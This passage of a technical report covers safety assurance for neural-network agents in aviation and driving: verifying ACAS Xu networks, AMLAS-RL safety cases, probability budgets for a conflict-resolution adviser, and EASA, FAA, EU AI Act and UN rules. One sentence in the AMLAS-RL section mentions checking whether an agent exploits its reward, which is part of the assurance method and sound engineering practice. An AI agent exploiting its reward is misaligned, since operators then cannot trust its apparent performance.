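| If it is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the tests would have shown only that the failure rate was at most one in 500,000. A search of every input can find much rarer faults.

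A property can also be wrong. Another one stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring action when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, and the researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A proof shows only that a network satisfies the property as written, so an expert has to check that the property describes what the aircraft should do.

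### Faster proofs and larger networks

Proofs for networks of this size have since become routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks in that year's round of the annual competition for verification programs. The programs proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in 47. The competition's six-hour limit for the whole set allows an average of 116 seconds per question.

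Larger networks are still hard to verify. The best program answered 38 of 60 questions about image classifiers, though 36 of the 60 were chosen because a leading program had taken a long time or failed to answer them. These classifiers recognise small pictures and are tiny compared with Alpamayo-R1.

The programs make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample, and one gave 955 such answers. Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic left their own proofs without a full guarantee. An assessor should therefore want the same result from two independent programs, or a proof that a simple checker can verify line by line. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

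Besides size, proofs for driving face the problem that nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values contain a pedestrian. Developers can prove that tiny changes to a particular photograph don't change a network's answer, but the proof covers only that photograph and nearly identical ones. Conflict resolution agents suit formal proof much better because they observe positions and speeds, so a condition such as "another aircraft is less than 5 miles away, directly ahead" translates into limits on three or four numbers. In a car, proof is most promising for the part that plans a path from a list of detected objects.

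When an exact proof is not feasible or a property fails for some inputs, a developer may want to know how often it fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property. The limits depend on an assumed distribution of encounters, so the developer again needs good records of real traffic.

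### From a safe network to a safe flight

A network can meet a requirement at every moment and still cause a collision. Suppose the requirement is that it never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A network that alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second meets this requirement each time, but the aircraft flies almost straight on toward the other one.

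Proofs therefore have to include the aircraft's movement. Most methods follow the aircraft and the network together for a limited time, usually seconds. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) remove the time limit by dividing the proof in two. For a car following another at constant speed, they first prove that the car will never hit the one ahead if its controller stays within certain limits. Full braking is always within the limits, but other choices are allowed only if enough distance remains. They then prove that the network's choice falls within the limits in every state that matters. A run-time filter would check the same condition during the drive, one state at a time.

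They also applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance in aircraft. In some scenarios, they proved that the system remains safe indefinitely. In others, they found counterexamples and mapped the regions where the network was unsafe. A developer could use those regions for retraining or have a backup take over in them. The proof assumes that the vehicles move as the equations describe, which is no longer true in their driving example if the car ahead brakes.

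Another approach is to compare a network with every entry in the table it is meant to reproduce. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at DLR (2026) did this for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The best networks were right on at least 97% of the data. The researchers stored the correct advice wherever a network differed from its table, so the combined system matches the table at every point. The combined system is almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

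This guarantee holds at the points in the table but not between them, and the system is only as safe as the table. The method also needs a table of correct answers, which the developers of a conflict resolution agent don't have. With such a table, they would have little need for reinforcement learning. They can still apply the principle of checking a finite set of situations completely and storing a safe action wherever the agent fails.

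### From hazard to safety claim

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a machine learning component while developing it. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and putting it into the larger system. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument, and if a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one.

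AMLAS assumes a model that learns from a fixed dataset. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Because the agent produces its own data by acting, the third stage delivers three plans instead of a dataset. One is for training, one is for the developers' own tests, and one is for verification by a separate team. The developers don't see the verification plan. Requirements apply to whole sequences of actions, since a single action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. The developers also record the reward and look for signs that the agent is exploiting it.

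Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones.

| | Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 runs | Verifiers' random test, 500 runs | Starting near the obstacle, 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per run | Average 15.9 | Average 15.5 | Average 23.5 |
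| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle seemed to pass the random tests but failed when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage. The separate team, which worked from its own plan, found a weakness that did not show in the developers' average.

However, the random results are weaker than they look. The vehicle would have to reach the goal in about 62.5% of the 1,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 60%. The evidence also has to match the wording of the claim, and an average of 15.9 steps does not show that no run went over 20.

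The verifiers also built a simplified model of the vehicle from 5,000 runs and checked it with a formal tool, which gave a success rate of 60.4%. The calculation is exact for the model, but the model's probabilities are estimates from the runs. The printed formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of its runs. The reported results show that this is only an error in the text, but a second person should check every formal requirement for such mistakes.

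### A safety case for a conflict resolution agent

Suppose an agent suggests turns and level changes to an air traffic controller in one en-route sector, and a run-time check blocks the suggestions it detects as unsafe. The most serious hazard is a suggestion that solves one conflict but sends the aircraft into another. The claim in the safety case is that the agent's suggestions cause a loss of separation less than once in 10 million flight hours in this sector, when there are no more than 15 aircraft and the radar data is at most 30 seconds old.

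Assume one suggestion per flight hour. Three things must go wrong together. The agent makes a bad suggestion, the check misses it and the controller accepts it. If the check misses one bad suggestion in 1,000 and the controller accepts half of those that get through, the agent may make a bad suggestion with a probability of at most

0.0000001 / (0.001 × 0.5) = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. Testing this takes 15,000 suggestions without a bad one, a far smaller task than 30 million hours.

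| Part of the claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one suggestion in 5,000 is bad | 15,000 conflicts drawn from recorded traffic, none with a bad suggestion; a failure search; instructors' grades | Traffic unlike the records; errors in the simulator |
| The check misses fewer than one bad suggestion in 1,000 | 3,000 planted bad suggestions, all blocked; a proof of the check's logic | Planted errors may be easier to catch than the agent's own |
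| Controllers reject at least half of the rest | At least 59 rejections of 100 planted errors, in busy traffic | Controllers may become less alert after months of good advice |
| The agent in use is the one tested | A record of the exact version; all tests repeated after retraining | Changes elsewhere, such as a new radar or new routes |

Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong in such a safety case. Suppose the reported positions are badly wrong in one suggestion in 100,000. The agent suggests a dangerous turn, the check approves it and the controller sees nothing unusual on the display, because all three rely on the same positions. This shared fault would cause a loss of separation 100 times as often as the claim allows. The safety case needs a separate argument about position data, perhaps based on a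 second source of positions.

Confidence also shrinks when the parts are combined. If each of the three figures has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85%. A developer can compensate by testing each part more thoroughly than it would need alone.

Once the agent is in use, its errors should go into a log that covers the whole sequence of events, as AMLAS-RL requires. Three bad suggestions in the first 5,000 would contradict the safety case within weeks, and the service should decide beforehand how it will respond if that happens.

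A similar safety case for a Level 2 car could not rely on most of the third row. A driver with 1.1 seconds can't be expected to reject half of the bad actions, so nearly all of the claimed safety has to come from the agent and its safeguard. The testing required therefore rises back towards the millions of hours.

### What the standards ask for

No single standard covers such a case from beginning to end. Four apply to road vehicles, and aviation is still waiting for its own.

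| Standard | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Control hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design is inadequate or people misuse it in foreseeable ways | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Extend both to AI components, with requirements for data, training, verification and monitoring | Published 2024 as a specification, a preliminary step towards a full standard |
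| UL 4600 | A complete safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | Third edition, 2023 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A process for developing and approving machine learning in aviation | Draft |

The Tempe collision shows the difference between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 would have applied if a sensor had broken, but the software that discarded a pedestrian's history worked as its designers intended, so the hazard belongs under ISO 21448. Most failures of a learning agent are of this second type, because the network does exactly what its weights determine.

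ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by how easily the driver could avoid the harm. This rating depends on how much time the driver has to react, and a developer who assumes an attentive driver will rate the hazard too low. UL 4600 avoids this problem because it does not cover human drivers, so it suits robotaxis better than co-driving. It requires a safety argument that an independent assessor can challenge, but no particular design or number of test hours. ISO 21448 likewise requires developers to set and justify their own validation targets.

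In aviation, a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a standard called ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it, under its older number AS6983, as forthcoming. The group planned for the first issue to cover only models that learn from labelled examples before use, which would exclude agents trained by reward. Christensen and colleagues also report that researchers have made machine learning fit the existing development rules only in selected applications and only up to level C, on a scale where A is the most critical. They consider standard methods insufficient above that level. The European regulator's learning-assurance guidance also tries to fill this gap.

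### When an explanation counts as evidence

A safety case can use an explanation if somebody has checked it against the agent. *Prophecy* (2025) does this most rigorously. It extracts rules from inside an ACAS Xu network, such as "if these neurons have values in this range, the advice is 'clear of conflict'". A verification program then searches for any input that meets the rule's condition but for which the network gives another action a better score. If none exists, the rule is exactly true of the network rather than an approximation. However, a controller could not read the rule because it refers to neurons, and it covers only inputs that meet its condition.

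| Explanation | Value as evidence |
|---|---|
| Rule proved for the network | Strong, for the situations the rule covers |
| Decision tree that replaces the agent | Strong, because the tree is now the policy |
| Decision tree that only imitates the agent | Weak; shows where to test |
| Counterfactual rerun in the simulator | Strong for that one situation |
| Split reward | Can reveal a wrong reward, but inherits the agent's errors about danger |
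| Saliency map or written reason | None until an experiment has confirmed it |
| Reason shown to the controller | None by itself; a trial with planted errors has to show better decisions |

A display of reasons would support the third part of the claim for the conflict resolution agent, that controllers reject at least half of the bad suggestions that reach them. The evidence would be the number of bad suggestions controllers rejected in the trial. If they liked the reasons but rejected fewer bad suggestions, the display would weaken the case and the developers should remove it.

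Explanations are often more useful for challenging a safety case than for supporting one. Mehmeti and colleagues' agent could have passed a million tests around its fixed no-fly zone, and the 3/n rule would then have put its failure rate below three in a million. But the zero Shapley values for the zone's coordinates would have shown an assessor that none of those tests had moved the zone.

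## What regulators require

A public authority must accept the safety case before an agent can fly or drive among other people. European aviation guidance describes in detail what explanations a controller should receive and when, but its current issue has no objectives for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Vehicle rules cover these agents as they do any others, but require very little explanation.

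### Who decides and who acts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives developers seeking approval non-binding guidance, although EASA can refer to it in a certification project. The paper sorts systems by how much authority they have.

| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person; the system supplies information | Checking an aircraft's climb for conflicts |
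| 1B | The person, with suggestions from the system | Choosing the best route or diversion |
| 2A | The system may decide and act on tasks assigned to it; the person oversees and can override | Conflict detection and resolution |
| 2B | Both, adjusting their plans together | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | The system; a person can override when needed | One person managing several drones |
| 3B | The system alone | Fully automatic control of a sector |

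EASA lists conflict resolution under Level 2A, but an agent that only suggests a turn fits the definition of Level 1B, because the controller still decides and gives the instruction. If the same agent sent the turn to the aircraft while the controller watched, it would be Level 2A. The level depends on the agent's authority, so the same trained network could need a separate approval for each use.

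Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035.

### Learning assurance

In conventional aviation software, engineers work from written requirements down to the code that meets them. A trained network has no line of code that implements a requirement such as "turn before the closed zone", so EASA adds what it calls learning assurance. The developer must show, with a suitable level of confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must also meet its requirements, work on data it has not seen and cope with disturbances.

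EASA limits how critical such a system may be. Air traffic software receives an assurance level from 1 to 4, with level 1 for software whose failure would have the most serious consequences. At first, EASA will limit models trained on labelled examples to levels 3 and 4, and models trained on unlabelled data to level 4. Engineers can often give a component a less demanding level when something independent guards against its failures. EASA does not yet allow this for items inside the part of the system that contains the trained model, so developers can't count on a run-time check there to lower the agent's level.

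### Whether reinforcement learning is in scope

Issue 2 defines reinforcement learning but leaves it to a later update. The rules EASA proposed in November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, also leave it for later. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend them to reinforcement learning.

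| Document | Reinforcement learning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2, March 2024 | Defined, but left for later | Published guidance |
| NPA 2025-07, 10 November 2025 | Left for later | Comments closed on 10 March 2026 |
| Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, 3 June 2026 | Included | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second proposal, planned for 2026 | Not known | Not published by 10 September 2026 |

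EASA has not yet published the outcome of its consultation on NPA 2025-07. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA's responses to the comments were still pending. The second proposal, which will connect the general requirements to the rules for each branch of aviation, had not appeared either. EASA's list of consultations from late July has no AI proposal among its 2026 entries.

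EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems to the proposed Issue 03. This is the most relevant text for the agents described here, but it is non-binding draft guidance. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the present phase of rule-writing from 2024 to 2027.

Existing law still applies to learning agents. An air traffic service that changes its equipment must assess the safety of the change, including its effect on people. But there is no agreed way to show that training by reward has produced a safe policy. Issue 2 relies heavily on representative datasets to show this, and agents trained by reward don't have them. The training and verification plans in AMLAS-RL could fill that gap, but EASA has not said it would accept them.

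Halldale also quotes EASA as ruling out learning during operation. An agent would have to stop learning before it entered service, and any retrained version would go through a controlled change process.

### Explanations for developers and investigators

EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators from those for the person using the system. For the first group, the developer must identify who needs an explanation and choose methods that meet their needs. Those methods should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs, reveal remaining bias and help show that the system has no unintended behaviour.

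EASA's example methods include saliency maps and simple models fitted around one decision. It calls them illustrative and notes that they apply mainly to image recognition. Given the results on Atari agents, an authority would learn very little from merely seeing a saliency map listed as the chosen method.

Four objectives concern monitoring. The system should indicate a confidence level for its output and check that this level is high enough, that its outputs stay within expected performance, and that its inputs resemble the conditions it was designed for. EASA asks about both the range and the distribution of inputs, so checking each value separately would not be enough.

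The confidence objective is hard to meet with a reinforcement learning agent because neither its action probabilities nor its Q-values measure confidence. If a policy gives a left turn a probability of 90%, that is how often it would choose the turn, not how likely the turn is to be safe. The developer would have to estimate uncertainty another way, for example from how much several separately trained copies of the agent disagree, and check the estimate against actual failures.

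The developer must also provide a way to record the system's operation. Recording should begin no later than when the system starts and continue for as long as it operates. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to tell when cooperation with the user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the controller's workstation.

### Explanations for the controller

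EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for explanations given to the user. These are necessary from Level 1B upwards, so the conflict-resolution adviser would need to provide them whether it only suggests turns or sends them itself. The table applies the main objectives to the case of the two head-on aircraft, in which the controller had seven minutes to decide with an early warning and five seconds with a late one. The last two columns give one possible interpretation and do not come from EASA.

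| Objective | What EASA asks for | Seven minutes left | Five seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (EXP-12) | The user can judge whether the action is appropriate | "Turn left 20°. Level below occupied" | "Descend 1,000 feet" |
| Level of detail (EXP-13) | Detail suited to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system | One line, with the closest distance | The instruction alone |
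| Timing (EXP-15) | A defined moment that allows for urgency and the user's needs | Before the controller gives the instruction | After the conflict |
| More on request (EXP-16) | Further detail when the user needs it | A "Why?" button | The same button, afterwards |
| Validity (EXP-17) | The explanation is valid | Simulator tests before use, with the level below empty | The same tests, on late conflicts |

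EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might contain information such as the goal of the action, the factors the system considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. A display that included all of this would not meet the objective on detail, and EASA warns that a long explanation loses its value if the user can't absorb it.

EASA sees no need or benefit in explaining time-critical decisions in real time. The explanation can come afterwards, and during the event controllers have to rely on what they learned in training. EASA calls this latent explainability, and it matches what users said in the TAPAS trials.

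The objective on validity is the most important of the five and the least developed. It is a single sentence, and Issue 2 offers no means of complying with it, although it gives advice on each of the others. The objective also does not specify whether a valid explanation must identify what caused the decision or only be consistent with it. Developers should adopt the first, stricter meaning, known as faithfulness, and test for it in a simulator.

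The advice on trust could also do harm. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, and those with little trust may want more. If the display followed that pattern, the controller most likely to accept a bad turn unchecked would see the least information that might reveal it. EASA (2026) itself warned, in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

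Certification rules for large aeroplanes already require manufacturers to design the flight deck to prevent and manage crew errors. EASA found no equivalent requirement for the design of air traffic control equipment, so the new rules will have to create one.

### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs and decisions people can't understand or trace, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also said that humans must remain the only decision-makers.

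EASA takes a different view on whether other evidence can compensate when nobody can understand a system's reasons for its decisions. One of the four parts of its framework exists because developers may be unable to open the black box completely, and it lets them address the remaining risk in other ways.

Taken literally, the pilots' rule would exclude the ACAS Xu networks even where Katz and colleagues proved the advice right for every input in a region, which seems too strict. But a proof or a safeguard doesn't help an investigator find out why an agent chose a dangerous turn that the safeguard then blocked, so the pilots are right to insist that the cause can be found after a failure.

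### The American approach

The US has no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives on explanations. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan of work that builds on existing approval processes, introduces AI step by step and relies on industry standards. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. A reinforcement learning agent with fixed weights belongs to the first kind, which the FAA considers easier to assure.

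The two regulators also disagree about language. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming", while the FAA warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because people must remain responsible. The disagreement is limited, though, since EASA also avoids the phrase "situation awareness" for machines.

The FAA and EASA work together. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, alongside Boeing, Thales and Amazon, in the group that helped develop EASA's NPA 2025-07. Both regulators follow the joint industry standard whose first issue will leave out reinforcement learning agents. For now, an American developer would have to negotiate with the regulator what evidence is needed in each case, much as a European one would.

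The FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating it, although a separate office oversees the controllers' side. It is therefore both the customer and the regulator for a tool such as SMART. A European air traffic service has to satisfy an outside authority.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft and cars

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that describe its capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, avoid relying on it too much and override it. Writers on automated driving and aviation often assume that these articles apply directly to such systems.

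The EU AI Act treats transport separately from products such as toys and medical devices. For motor vehicles and civil aviation, it limits its direct application and relies on sector law to introduce the requirements (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Article 2(2), as adopted in 2024, lists the few provisions that apply directly.

| Provision | Subject | Effect on an agent that is a safety component of a car or aircraft |
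|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | Classification as high-risk | Direct |
| Articles 102 to 109 | Changes to transport laws | Direct, but addressed to those who write the sector rules |
| Article 112 | Review of the Act | Direct, but addressed to the European Commission |
| Articles 8 to 15, including transparency and oversight | Duties for high-risk systems | Only through sector law |
| Article 86 | A person's right to an explanation of certain decisions | None |

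Article 108 changes the EU's main aviation law, and Articles 107 and 109 change two laws on vehicle approval. When the Commission writes new rules for AI safety components, it must take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account, but it does not have to copy them. EASA has begun this work for aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its new rules, lists laws on air traffic management and controller licensing among those EASA intends to amend. EASA's first proposal leaves out reinforcement learning, so a reinforcement learning agent can be high-risk under the Act before EASA has written any AI requirements for it.

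Article 13 is mostly about instructions and information for the organisation that uses the system, which a manual and good training could supply. Even its full text would not require the car to give a reason each time it brakes. Article 14 comes closer to requiring this, because a person assigned to oversee an agent has to be able to interpret what it does.

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved two start dates. Duties for high-risk uses such as employment and border control now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in products under EU sector laws start on 2 August 2028. Mondaq also reports that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system kept its start date of 2 August 2026. That could matter for a chatbot in a car's entertainment system, which is not a safety component. Articles 13 and 14 do not begin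 to bind a driving agent or a conflict-resolution adviser in August 2028. The sector rule sets the relevant date, and aviation's rule is not final.

### The UN rules for automated cars

Most countries outside North America approve vehicles using regulations agreed at the United Nations. Regulation No. 157, which covers lane keeping by Level 3 systems on motorways, sets the clearest time limit of any rule described here. After the car signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre that brings it to a stop, though it can start sooner after a severe failure.

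If the car knows about the problem in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop in time by itself. At 30 m/s, it covers 300 m in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use in this manoeuvre, takes another

30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 m.

The request must therefore come at least 412.5 m before the end, or 13.75 seconds at full speed. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond and keeps a four-second buffer has 3.3 of the ten seconds left, enough to read about 13 words.

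The regulation does not require the car to give the driver a reason during that time. The request must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel, together with a sound or vibration, and the manufacturer may add explanatory text. However, the car's data recorder must log whether the request came from a planned event, an unplanned event, a failure or an unavailable driver, so an investigator can learn the cause even if the driver was not told.

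The UN's new rules for automated driving systems cover more than lane keeping. The manufacturer must give the authority a safety case, show that it manages safety from design to retirement, and report on how its vehicles perform on the road. Authorities check those claims with audits and tests. The UN's vehicle forum adopted one version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. The first version can't take effect before about the start of 2027, because countries have six months to object.

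The new duty to store images should help investigators more than the older recorder, which logs events but not what the cameras saw.

If countries accept the October proposal on failed handovers, the vehicle may have to give the user a reason. That explanation would come too late to help the driver decide whether to take control, but it could stop a confused driver from grabbing the wheel during the manoeuvre.

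These rules don't cover Level 2, where the driver remains responsible throughout. A separate regulation, No. 171, requires Level 2 systems to check whether the driver is paying attention and warn them if they aren't.

### Germany's duty on the driver

While the UN regulations govern the vehicle, Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2017 to allow Level 3 driving, also governs the driver. Drivers may take their attention off the road while the system drives, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive as intended.

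The second duty is harder to meet. Suppose the car drives into roadworks that it was not designed for and doesn't alert the driver, who is reading. A court could still decide that the cones and signs were obvious. To meet this duty, drivers have to know the system's limits before the journey.

The Act requires the system to announce a takeover with "sufficient" time in reserve, but doesn't specify how many seconds or require the system to give a reason. The car must record its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover, or a fault occurs. These records can show who was driving, but not why the agent acted as it did.

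### Explanations, evidence and time limits

| Rule | Explanation to the user | Evidence for the authority | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's Issue 2 (guidance, without reinforcement learning) | Yes, from Level 1B | Learning assurance, monitoring and records | None in seconds; the developer defines the timing |
| EU AI Act, through sector law | Instructions and means of oversight, but no reason for each decision | Yes, in the form the sector rule sets | None for explanations |
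| UN Regulation No. 157 | A takeover request; the reason is optional | Documents, audits and tests | Normally ten seconds before the car begins to stop |
| UN rules for automated driving systems | A reason only under the October proposal, and only after a failed handover | Safety case, tests and reports from use | Seven seconds of images before and after an event |
| Germany's Road Traffic Act | A takeover request, without a reason | The manufacturer's declaration and a record of who was driving | "Sufficient" time, without a figure |

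Only EASA's guidance calls for an explanation that lets the user judge a particular decision. The vehicle rules put more weight on evidence for the authority, which makes sense when a driver has about a second to act, but less sense when the driver has ten. None of the rules limits how long an explanation may take to compute or read, so developers have to work out a limit from the time budget and include it in the safety case.
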